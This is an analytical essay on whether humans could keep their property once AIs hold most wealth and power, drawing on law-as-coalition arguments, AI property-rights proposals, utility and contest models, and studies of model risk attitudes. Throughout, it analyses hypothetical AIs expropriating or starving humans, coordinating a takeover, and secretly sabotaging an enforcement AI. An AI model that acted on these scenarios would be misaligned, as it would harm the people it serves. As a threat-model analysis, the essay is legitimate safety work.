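Suppose there is no law and nobody is stronger than all the others combined. The strongest coalition takes what it likes, and the continuing conflict harms everyone. Grace argues that law ends this because the members of a very large group commit in advance to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. A bully who picks on someone weak then has to face everybody else, so the victim needn't be strong or own much to be protected. The arrangement lasts as long as the members who hold most of the group's power keep their commitment.

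Grace gives two reasons for keeping shared rules that don't depend on human nature. One is that changing sides is dangerous. Anyone who plans to rob a minority must recruit a majority without alerting people who would punish the plan, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of keeping the plan secret is about 90% after approaching 10 people and less than 1% after approaching 500.

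The other reason is precedent. A majority that robs one minority shows that such majorities can form. This makes the next one easier to organize, and its victims may include members of the first. A few members may be confident of always being on the winning side, but unless they hold most of the power themselves, they need allies who can't be so sure.

Grace cautioned that the elderly and the left-handed may owe their security to sympathy rather than law, since most people wouldn't rob them even if they could do it safely. AIs might lack that sympathy. She saw better evidence of law's effect in the treatment of people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that such people fare worse than others but much better than they would without law, though she hadn't looked into it extensively.

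### Why nobody robs Alaska

Assadi developed the argument from precedent in January 2026, using Alaska as his example. Property there, excluding federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the other states hold back mainly because everyone else would fear being next. People would also stop working and investing, so even owners whose property was untouched would find less to buy.

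Some invented figures show how this protects a small holding. Suppose property in the other states is worth $150 trillion, and seizing Alaska's would make owners nervous enough to lower that value by 1%. The other states would lose $1.5 trillion to gain $1 trillion. More generally, if the strong own *W* and a taking lowers its value by a fraction *d*, the taking pays only when

*G* > *d* × *W*

Alaska's property is about 0.67% of *W* in this example, so any *d* above 0.67% protects it. A holding a hundredth the size needs a *d* of only 0.0067%. A shrinking share therefore makes owners safer, provided *d* doesn't shrink too. But *d* might shrink, because other owners may ignore a small taking or see little resemblance between themselves and its victims. Most of the disagreement about Assadi's argument is about the size of *d*.

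His evidence that *d* can be large comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and abolished private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he said that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the combined population of Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg by almost 60%. Some of the collapse must have been due to the civil war and the years of world war before it. Because the Bolsheviks took from nearly everybody, their failure shows that an economy needs property rights, but not that it needs to extend them to every small group.

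Assadi also argues that respect for property need not be peculiar to humans. For most of history people were hunter-gatherers, who expected a successful hunter to share his kills and sometimes murdered one who refused. Assadi concludes that large societies respect property because it solves coordination problems, and that AIs would face similar problems. If he is right, the strong can respect the property of the weak without liking them, sharing their values or even trading with them. Amazon, for example, leaves alone a man selling ice cream on the beach, although he may never understand how the company works.

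### Peace that depends on trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have property rights, and rights to make contracts and sue over injuries. But they expect peace to come from the profits of trade. Their model starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. If humans and AIs ignore each other, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Only the order of these payoffs matters.

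Enforceable contracts also let the two sides make small deals, with each side gaining 3 per deal. They can keep dealing indefinitely unless one side attacks, which ends the game. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from the most successful attack. Peace is still not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better if it attacks too. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights would help by signaling that humans intend to cooperate.

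The model leaves out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. The paper says that including it would generally just require more deals. This holds only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, and attacking is the better choice. Frequent deals would make the discount smaller, since little time would pass between them.

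A smaller prize also makes trade more attractive. If an attack would bring in 50 instead of 5,000, 17 deals would be worth more. But trade protects owners only if they have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs would otherwise do best to seize humans' resources. Humans could sell those resources, but only until they ran out, so lasting safety depends on having labor to sell.

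Salib and Goldstein think that labor could stay valuable even after AIs are better at everything, just as a country that makes everything more efficiently can still gain from trade. But this depends on what the AIs are short of. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work, since people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to take the power supply and let people starve, because people use energy too.

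They also cite evidence that economic ties reduce violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The second finding is closer to Assadi's argument, since owning shares was enough to change how people voted. But both sides in these cases still had work and goods to offer, whereas Assadi wants to protect humans who offer neither and live entirely on income from what they own.

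### Drawing the line at the useless

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, thought this was the weakest point in Assadi's argument. Property rights are useful because they let productive agents plan and invest. If humans produce nothing by 2100, protecting their property does little for the economy. Alaskans would also fight back, and Filan could easily imagine himself in their position. A hardworking AI might not see itself in an idle human, and it could support a rule that protected only those who did useful work.

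Assadi asked Filan to imagine three grades of AI. The weakest would see humans lose their property and worry that they were next. Filan replied that even the weakest AIs would be doing useful work, so they would be safe. Assadi answered that newer AIs would eventually make them obsolete, leaving them with savings but no work, like the humans. An AI that expected this would be foolish to help set a precedent that the strong may take property from those who do no useful work.

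Suppose such an AI owns 100 and would gain 1 from its share of the humans' property. It should refuse to take part if doing so raises its own chance of later losing everything by more than about one percentage point. This threshold is low because the human holding is small. But if the AI expects later AIs to rob it whatever it does now, this risk gives it no reason to refuse.

Assadi suggested that AIs might also want to retire and enjoy their wealth. Filan doubted that a company building AIs to work would give them that wish, and Assadi didn't want to rest his case on that possibility. They also discussed whether upgrades could keep an AI useful forever, so that it never had to fear becoming obsolete. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because their makers could design them for it.

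Filan then imagined a workforce with no humans, in which 60% are AIs that nobody could ever surpass and 40% are lesser AIs. Assadi thought that if the top AIs robbed the humans, the lesser AIs might be frightened into a general strike, or at least into demanding higher wages. Filan pointed out that the top AIs could kill the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. They would then gain more from conquest than people do, because people can't fill a conquered territory with copies of themselves. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the victims could destroy them, and that an economy might always need small, cheap AIs for repetitive jobs. Neither could say how hard it would be to protect the computers.

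The treatment of animals gives some reason to doubt that fear of precedent is very powerful. Filan suggested that if it were, people who expect AIs to surpass them would not kill pigs, for fear of setting an example. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about AIs in this way, whereas every AI will know that stronger ones are coming, and that animals take no part in any system of mutual restraint. Filan observed that people who work on AI risk have thought about it, yet vegetarians are not a majority even among them.

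Even if most AIs take nothing from humans, one may. Filan worried that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that once one had, the others would have less reason to refrain. With a few hundred such AIs, at least one would probably start. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but hoped that AIs would police one another, which Grace's account of law depends on.

### Takings that break no rule

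Punishment and fear of precedent protect owners against different dangers. Punishment deals with the lone thief. Fear of precedent does little to stop him, because he keeps everything he takes while the damage to confidence falls on everyone. But if the strong decide together to take a group's property, nobody has defected and there is nobody to punish, so only fear of the precedent protects the group. A legislature, for example, can vote openly to seize a minority's land, without the secrecy that makes Grace's plotters so easy to catch.

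A government could take everything owned by people over 90. Voters would probably refuse, because many of them love someone that old and most hope to reach that age themselves. AIs might have no such affection for humans. They would then refuse only if they expected to become obsolete and thought the precedent would still matter when they did.

A tax can have the same effect while causing less alarm. Suppose the land under a family's house would earn $500,000 a year as part of a data center, and AIs with a majority of votes tax all land at its full rental value. An AI firm on the next plot can pay the tax from its computing earnings, but the family can't. Nor can the family sell the land for much, because any buyer would owe the same tax, so it leaves with little more than the value of the building. The law treats the firm and the family alike, and no AI has reason to fear losing its property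 for being useless.

A land tax that wiped out the sale value of land would also hurt AIs that own land, which would discourage them from passing it unless humans owned most of the land or the AIs received the revenue. Humans would be safest owning the same assets as powerful AIs. They could hold shares in a wide range of fast-growing firms, for example, so that a tax heavy enough to ruin them would hit AI shareholders as well, though a family whose only asset is its home couldn't easily do this.

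Salib and Goldstein consider the same danger in reverse: human governments might tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' property rights become worthless. They note that foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote face a similar risk, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because this would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. This is encouraging for minorities who work or trade, but much less so for owners who have nothing to sell, since a government that drove them away would lose only their taxes.

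Assadi's argument is also weaker against partial takings. When Filan asked whether a war might wipe out 10% of human property, Assadi said this was much more likely if AIs had no property rights. Even if they have those rights, he expects wars and revolutions to continue and some people to lose what they own. He argues mainly against extermination and total expropriation, so a group could lose a third of its land, as the Senecas did, without contradicting his argument.

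### Where the protection fails

Assadi and Grace both accept that shared rules offer no protection against an agent stronger than everyone else combined. Such an agent needs no allies and has nobody to fear, so it can ignore any precedent it sets. In his essay, Assadi gave a 5–10% chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own programs faster and faster without needing more chips. He thought the rapid rise of a single AI was the main way his proposal could fail. On AXRP, he put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at about 5–10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

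Somewhat less concentrated power can also cause trouble. Grace points out that three agents who together match everyone else would find a takeover much easier to organize than millions would. With the same 1% chance of betrayal per person approached, a plotter who needs only two partners has a 98% chance of keeping the secret. A weak owner's safety depends on how many strong agents there are and how evenly they share power, and little on how far the owner has fallen below them.

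Near-perfect coordination would have the same effect as a single ruler. Agents that could make unbreakable agreements could rob humans and still trust one another not to steal. Assadi thinks AIs will coordinate better than people but not that well. Even fully rational parties may hide their strength from one another or be unable to guarantee what they will do later. Some writers expect AIs to solve this by showing each other their code, but he notes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs could instead jointly design another AI, a "treaty bot", to enforce an agreement, but one party might secretly build in a flaw.

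An obvious dividing line between groups is dangerous even when power is widely spread. If everyone can see who belongs to which side, each of the strong expects the others to join an attack, so nobody has to risk recruiting them. Robbing everyone on one side also looks like a special case, so people on the other side needn't fear that they are next. The Senecas held their land under a treaty that didn't cover their neighbors, so the neighbors could watch Congress override it without doubting their own titles.

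Grace therefore thinks humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all living under one law. Assadi likewise wants AIs to join the existing property system gradually. In his reading of colonial history, the worst expropriations mostly happened between peoples who shared no legal system. He adds that denying AIs rights would itself separate them from humans and give them a common grievance.

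Mixing might make it harder to separate humans from AIs without obscuring Filan's distinction between owners who work and owners who don't. A company with human shareholders and AI staff mixes the two groups, but its payroll makes it easy to tell which owners work there.

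## Does the gain from taking fall as the share falls?

If a holding stays the same size while an agent grows a thousand times richer, taking the holding would still add the same amount to the agent's wealth. Whether the agent has less reason to take it depends on what the agent weighs that gain against.

Let *W* be the agent's wealth, *s* the value of the holding to the agent, and *c* the cost of taking it. Assume for now the attempt is certain to succeed. If the agent owns almost everything, *s*/*W* is nearly equal to the owner's relative stake.

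### Four ways of counting the cost

Suppose taking the holding uses up a fixed amount of resources *c*, such as fuel and machine time. The agent ends up with *W* + *s* − *c* if it takes the holding and *W* if it doesn't, so it takes the holding whenever *s* > *c*. The decision doesn't depend on the agent's wealth or on the share. This is true even if the agent barely values extra wealth, as long as it prefers more to less.

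A billionaire might still leave a coin on the pavement because she has better uses for her time. Economists call what she would lose by stopping an opportunity cost, and it can grow with wealth. If it is a fraction *a* of the agent's wealth, so that *c* = *aW*, the agent takes only when

*s*/*W* > *a*

A falling share then protects the owner. But the billionaire could pay someone else to collect coins, and the cost would be that person's wage instead of her own time. Similarly, an AI could run another copy of itself. If an agent can add attention whenever it needs to, *c* is fixed again, and the agent's lack of time no longer protects the owner.

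The cost can also be moral. Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it, and that sparing the owner is worth a fixed amount *k* on the same scale. It takes only when

ln(*W* + *s*) − ln *W* = ln(1 + *s*/*W*) > *k*

For a small holding, this condition is roughly *s*/*W* > *k*. A *k* of 0.01 means the agent would give up about 1% of its wealth to spare the owner, however rich it became. The argument from slight goodwill needs this kind of proportional caring, and any *k* above 4.5 parts in ten billion would save Earth's sunlight. But diminishing utility alone does not protect the owner. If *k* is zero, the agent takes the holding at every level of wealth, because any gain, however small, is enough reason to take it.

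An agent with linear utility values each unit of resources as much as the last, so its gain from taking the holding is *s* however rich it becomes. If it puts a fixed weight *m* on sparing the owner, it takes the holding whenever *s* > *m*.

The table follows a holding worth 1 as the agent's wealth rises from 1 to 1,000 to 1,000,000.

| Agent's wealth | Fixed cost of 0.5 | Cost of 1% of wealth | Logarithmic utility, moral weight 0.01 | Linear utility, moral weight 0.5 |
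|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain 1, cost 0.5: takes | Gain 1, cost 0.01: takes | Gain 0.69: takes | Gain 1: takes |
| 1,000 | Gain 1, cost 0.5: takes | Gain 1, cost 10: leaves | Gain 0.001: leaves | Gain 1: takes |
| 1,000,000 | Gain 1, cost 0.5: takes | Gain 1, cost 10,000: leaves | Gain 0.000001: leaves | Gain 1: takes |

The agent stops taking once its wealth passes about 100 in the two middle columns, but never stops in the outer columns. If the fixed cost and the linear agent's moral weight had been 2 instead of 0.5, the agent would have left the holding alone at every level of wealth, so the owner would have been as safe when the agent was poor as when it was rich.

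### How quickly extra wealth loses its value

Logarithmic utility belongs to a family that economists write as

*u*(*W*) = *W*^(1−θ) / (1−θ)

where θ measures how fast extra wealth loses its value. Linear utility has θ = 0, and logarithmic utility is the limit as θ approaches 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of economic growth and the risk of extinction from AI, uses values from 0.7 to 2, a range that comfortably covers reasonable estimates for people.

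The gain from taking a small holding is about *s*/*W*^θ. If *s* stays fixed while wealth rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the gain shrinks by a factor of about 126 when θ is 0.7, 1,000 when θ is 1, and 1,000,000 when θ is 2. In all three cases, an agent with a slight preference for sparing the owner would eventually leave the holding alone.

But the share is the right measure of the gain only for logarithmic utility. Suppose an owner's share stays at 1% while the agent's wealth grows a thousandfold. Taking that 1% is worth as much as before to an agent with logarithmic utility, about eight times as much to one with θ = 0.7, and a thousandth as much to one with θ = 2. So if the value of extra wealth falls fast enough as the agent gets richer, a holding can become safer without its share shrinking.

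These estimates describe people, who mostly want money for things they can have enough of, such as food. An agent that wanted to fill the universe with something might never have enough.

### When the holding grows too

Land near a growing city becomes more valuable as the city becomes richer, even if the land's share of the city's wealth falls. For example, suppose the holding's value grows with the square root of the agent's wealth. As the agent's wealth grows from 1 to 1,000 and then to 1,000,000, the holding's value rises from 1 to about 32 and then to 1,000, but its value as a share of the agent's wealth falls from 100% to 3.2% and then to 0.1%.

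At a wealth of 1,000, the agent whose costs are 1% of its wealth and the logarithmic agent with a moral weight of 0.01 both now take the holding, which they left alone in the table. They stop only when their wealth reaches about 10,000, a hundred times the earlier threshold. If the holding had grown as fast as their wealth, they would never have stopped.

A fixed cost is worse for the owner. If taking the holding costs 5, the agent leaves it alone when it is worth 1 and takes it when it is worth 32, so the owner is safe with the larger share and loses the holding after the share has fallen. A city council may decide that a distant pasture isn't worth the lawyers' fees, then want it once the suburbs have reached it and the council needs land for a railway station. The linear agent behaves the same way if its moral weight is 5.

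### Several aims or one total

An agent that divides its resources among several aims can more easily be kind in small ways than one that maximizes a single total. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility both for its own projects and for leaving the owners in peace, and gives the owners 0.1% of the total weight. It does best by spending 0.1% of its resources on them. That is 1 unit when it has 1,000 and 1,000 units when it has a million, at which point it can easily spare a holding worth 1.

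Suppose an agent maximizes a single total that counts each unit of wealth in its own projects as 1 and each unit in the owners' hands as 0.9. It takes everything the owners have, even though it cares about them almost as much as about itself. If it counted their units as 1.1, it would leave their holding alone and give them all its own wealth too. No level of regard would lead this agent to set aside a modest sum for them.

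Real agents may combine diminishing and constant returns. For example, an agent might spend its first 100 units on comforts, each worth less than the one before, and everything beyond that on expansion, where every unit is worth 1. If *x* units of comforts are worth 100 ln *x* to it, one extra unit is worth about 69 when it has 1 unit, but only 1 when it has 1,000 or a million. Anyone who watched it grow from 1 to 100 units would see extra wealth matter less and less, and might wrongly expect this to continue.

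A mixture of this kind is plausible for a very rich agent, because it satisfies the wants that money can satisfy first. Its remaining aims may be ones that no amount of wealth would satisfy. If so, people's modest appetites are a poor guide to how owners of whole galaxies would behave.

### When the attempt might fail

Diminishing utility can also protect owners when a taking might fail, because it makes an agent reluctant to gamble. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill have proposed using this reluctance to make deals with AIs whose goals differ from ours. An AI that maximizes expected resources would demand more than we could pay in return for not rebelling, whereas a sufficiently risk-averse one might accept a small payment.

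Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train AI models to have this attitude. Their target was the utility function

*u*(*x*) = −*e*^(−0.01*x*)

with *x* in dollars. An agent with this function values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained models to act as if those descriptions were true of them. The character took hold much more readily in Google's Gemma models than in Alibaba's Qwen models.

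Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of seizing $1 million and gets nothing if it fails. An AI that cares only about expected dollars would want $100,000 to leave the money alone. One with the target utility function would accept −100 ln 0.9, or about $11, which even a very poor group could afford.

But the price rises with the chance of success. It is about $69 if that chance is 50%, $461 if it is 99%, and the full million if success is certain. Risk aversion therefore doesn't protect owners who have become completely helpless, unless someone else might stop the agent.

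The agent's own wealth doesn't affect these prices, because this utility function leads to the same choice between gambles whether the agent has $10 or $10 million. But its wealth can determine whether a moral weight stops it from taking a holding. At $1,000, all the further wealth in the universe could add only about 0.00005 to the agent's utility, so a moral weight of 0.0001 would make it spare even an enormous holding.

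### What people do when they divide money

Economists use two standard games to test generosity. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything.

In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) ran the ultimatum game in Indian villages with unusually large sums. The stakes were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees (about $0.41 to $410), and a day's wage was around 100 rupees. The researchers also nudged players toward low offers to see whether others would reject them.

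As the stakes rose, players offered a smaller percentage but more rupees. A blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), reports that responders rejected more than a quarter of the offers at stakes of 2,000 rupees, but only one of 24 at 20,000. People usually won't give up months of wages to punish an unfair offer, even if they would spend a few rupees to do so.

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combines 31 results from 21 papers, covering 3,233 participants. Larney and her colleagues measured effects by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread among individuals. A *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For Andersen's experiment they calculated a *d* of 0.27, meaning that players offered lower percentages at high stakes. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09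 to 0.62, so they couldn't rule out the possibility that stakes had no effect.

Across all the ultimatum games, the size of the stakes had practically no effect on the percentage offered (*d* = 0.02). In dictator games, people gave a slightly smaller percentage when they had more to divide (*d* = 0.14). This effect seemed to grow with the difference in stakes. The trend predicted a *d* of about 0.44 for a hundredfold difference, the largest tested in any of the dictator games.

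This lends moderate support to the view that generosity costs the rich little. In dictator games, people give about 28% on average. If someone who gives $2.80 out of $10 gave only 10% out of $1,000, the recipient would still get $100. The percentage given can therefore fall as wealth grows and still protect a holding of fixed size. An agent that became a million times richer and a thousand times less generous in percentage terms would still give up a thousand times as much.

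The dictator game is the better test, since offers in the ultimatum game partly reflect fear of rejection. But even dictators are dividing a windfall from an experimenter, and Larney and colleagues excluded games in which players had earned the money. The typical high stake in the dictator games was only $20. A player with $20 to divide is also no richer than one with $5, so these experiments varied the size of the prize, while the argument about shrinking shares concerns the wealth of the person who might take it.

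*Do Wealth Differences Affect Fairness Considerations?* reports an ultimatum experiment that did vary wealth, by giving participants large and very unequal sums at the start. Participants behaved fairly at first. Over time the rich became more selfish, partly because they came to feel they deserved their position, and the poor learned to tolerate the selfishness. We would expect this if wealth changes how much people care about fairness, but the formulas above assume it doesn't.

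Experiments have also measured how much more reluctant people are to take money than to withhold a gift. In a taking game, one player starts with the money and the other, called the dictator, decides how much to take. Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 such experiments and found that dictators left the other player 35.5% of the money, compared with 27.5% when they were giving from their own. The difference (*d* = 0.26) was larger when players had earned the money. Unusually high stakes had no statistically significant effect on it.

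People therefore seem only a little reluctant to take from others. They still took nearly two-thirds of someone else's money when the rules of a game allowed it. Few of them would empty a stranger's wallet, so the games probably understate how much ordinary property rules restrain people.

Flage explains the difference with a model by the economists Steven Levitt and John List, in which people care about both an action's effect on their wealth and its moral cost. The logarithmic agent with a moral weight has the same structure, but Levitt and List allow the moral cost to depend on the size of the sum and on who owns it. If that cost were proportional to the owner's loss, a sufficiently rich logarithmic agent would spare large holdings as well as small ones, because taking more would increase the moral cost at least as much as the gain.

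The Big Robber game suggests that people don't count losses this way when many victims share them. In the experiment, reported in *Selfish to the Masses*, half of the 640 participants could each take up to half the earnings of 16 others. A robber could get at most about €100. More than half of the robbers took the maximum, over 80% took at least a third of the victims' earnings, and almost everyone took something. The same people were generous when dividing €10 with one other person.

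The experimenters' explanation is that robbing a group brings a large gain while creating a relatively small gap between the robber's share of the total and each victim's. If 17 people start with 10 units each, the robber ends up with 90 and each victim with 5. Their shares are 53% and 3%, a gap of 50 percentage points. Someone who keeps all 10 units in a dictator game gains far less but creates a gap of 100 points.

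For a tiny holding, it then matters whether the agent considers the owner alone or together with others. The logarithmic agent with wealth of 1,000 and a moral weight of 0.01 spares a single holding worth 1. Sixteen such holdings are together worth 1.6% of its wealth, so it takes them all if the moral weight applies once to the whole decision, but spares them all if the weight applies once for each owner.

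### Telling the cases apart

One could test which of the four cases describes an agent by making it richer and measuring the value of the largest holding it will leave alone. If this limit stays the same, the agent's wealth doesn't protect anyone. If the limit rises in proportion to the agent's wealth, a falling share protects the holder. A limit that rises 126-fold when wealth rises a thousandfold would suggest a moral weight and a θ of 0.7.

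A test should also vary the effort that taking requires. If an agent leaves small holdings alone because it is busy, it should take them once taking is effortless. If it still leaves them alone, it must have a moral reason or fear the consequences. To distinguish these, the test must also lead the agent to believe that nobody will find out.

No experiment has done quite this with AI systems. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) took the closest measurements in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20, to find the sure amount each model valued as much as the gamble. Among OpenAI's full-size models, that amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they classify as perfectly risk-neutral.

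Most of the newest models in the study maximized expected value and often ignored what the payoffs were or who received them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context. Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and very often refused to choose.

The trend toward risk neutrality looks bad for small owners because it resembles linear utility, under which an agent's growing wealth protects nobody. However, Mikaelson and colleagues caution that their test can't separate a dislike of risk from a declining value of extra resources, and that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. The test also doesn't measure moral weight. A model could value every token equally and still refuse to take one from somebody else.

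## Does a shrinking group lose the power to resist?

In Kulveit's sequence, people lose their share of capital first and their share of useful force soon after. Economists have studied the link between capital and force since the 1960s, mainly to understand lobbying, lawsuits and wars. In their models, a poorer side often does better in a fight than one would expect from its resources, but only under conditions that many small owners don't meet.

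### Effort and the chance of winning

In a contest model, each side chooses how much effort to spend on a dispute, and the two efforts together determine who is likely to win. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the usual formula. If an owner spends *X* and an attacker spends *Y*, the owner's chance of winning is

*p* = *X*^*r* / (*X*^*r* + *Y*^*r*)

where *r* measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. Suppose the owner spends 10 and the attacker 100. The owner's chance is 24% if *r* is 0.5, 9% if *r* is 1, and only 1% if *r* is 2.

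Under this formula, anyone who spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends a penny. It can't explain why people sometimes surrender, or why neighbors often leave each other alone. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, therefore proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*g*(*Y* − *X*)))

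Here *g* plays a similar role to *r*. A side that gives up can still keep something, because victors get tired, lack information, and would need a lot of resources to track down everything worth taking. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and *g* is 0.04. The side that values the prize more spends about 66. The other side does best by spending nothing, and it still keeps 6.7% of the prize.

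This could favor small owners. People often value their own land more than a stranger does, so the attacker may be the one who gives up. But the owner must be able to afford the 66, and the loser can be left with very little. If force were so cheap that the attacker spent 200, an owner who surrendered would keep 0.03%.

An attacker's wealth matters less in these models than how effective its force is. In Tullock's version with *r* = 1, if the prize is worth 100 to each side, both do best by spending 25, and each wins half the time. An attacker with a million has no reason to spend more on that prize than an attacker with a thousand. But if each dollar the attacker spends counts for ten of the owner's, the owner's chance of winning falls from a half to one in eleven. Falling behind economically also lowers an owner's chance if the owner can no longer afford to spend 25.

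### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer used the term "paradox of power" for the tendency of poorer contenders to gain ground on richer ones. In his model, each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting, and the two sides then fight over everything they produced.

Suppose one side has 100 units and the other has 50, with *r* = 1. Each does best by putting 37.5 units into fighting, which is three-quarters of the poorer side's resources but three-eighths of the richer side's. They produce 75 with the rest, and each can expect half of it. The poorer side starts with a third of the resources and ends with half the income, because it has less production of its own to give up and more of the other side's to win.

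The poorer side still lost by fighting. If both sides had lived in peace, it would have had 50 instead of 37.5. Its absolute stake fell by a quarter, even though its relative stake rose.

In this example, once the richer side has more than three times as much as the poorer side, the poorer side runs out of resources and can no longer match its effort. The poorer side's share may still grow. If it has 1 unit against 100, it spends its whole unit on fighting, the richer side spends about 9, and the poorer side ends up with about 10% of what is produced. But if *r* is 4, the poorer side gets only about 0.85%, less than the 1% it started with. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith likewise conclude in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when conflict is decisive enough.

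For small owners, the assumption that both sides' goods are at stake is a bigger problem. In the model, the poorer side fights hard because it might win the richer side's goods. The Senecas had no prospect of winning a share of New York by resisting a dam. If only the small holding is at stake, its owners have no material reason to spend more on defending it than it is worth to them, and the paradox mostly disappears.

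A group that can't win may still be able to do serious harm to the stronger side. On AXRP, Assadi pointed to insurgencies, in which weak groups often inflict considerable damage before they lose. Filan added that the more valuable the stronger side's property is, the easier it is for the weaker side to destroy something valuable. This kind of resistance raises *C*, the cost of taking, even if it leaves *p* unchanged. It would also become more powerful as the stronger side grew richer, unless, as Filan conceded, that side also became much better at security.

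### What the weaker side is worth buying off for

Each side's chance of winning a fight affects what it will accept, even when nobody fights. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly. Fighting usually destroys some of what they are fighting over, so some way of dividing it would usually leave both sides better off.

Let everything in dispute be worth 1. The weaker side has a chance *p* of winning it all in a war, and it loses *c* by fighting, whether or not it wins. Its expected payoff from war is then *p* − *c*, as Powell (1996) sets out in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*. If the stronger side can force it to choose between accepting an offer and fighting, the stronger side has no reason to offer more than *p* − *c*.

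If *c* is 0.1 and the weaker side has a 30% chance of winning, it gets an offer of 0.2. If its chance is 5%, then *p* − *c* is −0.05. Fighting would leave the weaker side worse off than having nothing, so the stronger side offers nothing and the weaker side accepts. The group loses all its bargaining power when *p* falls to *c*, even though it still has a 10% chance of winning.

This result depends on treating the weaker side's cost of fighting as fixed. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, so war is worth *p*(1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.1, the same two groups could demand 0.27 and 0.045, and any group with some chance of winning could demand a share. A fixed cost seems closer to a small group's position, because its deaths and burned houses are a loss whatever its chance of winning.

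It also matters who has to start the fight. Suppose refusing an offer leaves everything as it is unless the stronger side attacks. If the weaker side holds a share *h* and attacking costs the stronger side *c*, the attack pays only when

*h* − *p* > *c*

A group with a 5% chance of winning could then keep up to 15% of the total before attacking it became worthwhile. If the group instead had to choose between accepting the other side's terms and fighting, it would get nothing. An established boundary protects a weak owner partly because anyone who wants the land must start the fight, but once settlers have built farms across the boundary, the owner must start it.

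If the owner has almost no chance of winning a war with a fixed cost, growth elsewhere gives no extra protection against that war, because the growth shrinks *h* and *c* in the same proportion.

### The gap between power and holdings

Before Powell's model, scholars of international relations disagreed about whether an equal balance of power or a large imbalance was more peaceful, and statistical studies had given conflicting answers. As one side grows weaker, it becomes more likely to accept any particular demand, but the stronger side also demands more.

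Powell modeled two states that take turns proposing how to divide a territory, each unsure how willing the other is to fight. The danger of war depended on the gap between the existing division and the division each side could expect from fighting. If the gap was small, neither side could gain enough from war to outweigh its losses, and the probability of war was zero. Beyond that point, the probability generally rose as the gap widened. A division of 95 to 5 can therefore be peaceful if power is also divided 95 to 5, while an equal division can be dangerous if one side is much stronger.

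If a group's share of power falls from 30% to 10% and its share of the land falls at the same rate, its neighbors would only lose by going to war. But if the group still has 30% of the land, its neighbors would gain from a war in which they lost less than 20% of the total, and they will press for concessions until the gap between its land and its power has narrowed. Zvi's prediction that powerless humans are in danger if they don't lose their wealth fast enough follows the same reasoning.

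A falling relative stake may be less protective than this suggests, because a group can close the gap by giving up what it can't defend. Its members would hardly call that safety. Powell was explaining wars, and an owner can lose a great deal without one. In his model, if each side knows the other's strength and willingness to fight, they never go to war, because a dissatisfied side gets enough concessions to satisfy it. Peace between a strong group and a weak one may therefore mean that the weak group is secure, or that it gives way whenever the strong group asks.

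The model also has only two parties, and the winner takes everything. A real minority usually has no chance of conquering the majority, so *p* is close to zero and the gap is roughly the size of its holding. In that case a small holding does mean a small gap. But the model leaves out the other strong parties whose willingness to side with a victim was central to Grace's account of law.

Extreme inequality of power may cause fighting in another way. Schaller and Skaperdas found that when one side is much stronger, its chance of winning a conflict can exceed the share it would get by bargaining. Both sides may also invest less beforehand if they expect to fight than if they expect to bargain. Schaller and Skaperdas conclude that more balanced institutional support for the two sides would make peace more likely.

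### Why a declining group can't rely on promises

A group that expects to grow weaker might accept less now in return for a guarantee about the future, and both sides would prefer this to war. But *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising side is dominant. The rising side may be sincere today and still want to renegotiate in twenty years, when nobody can stop it.

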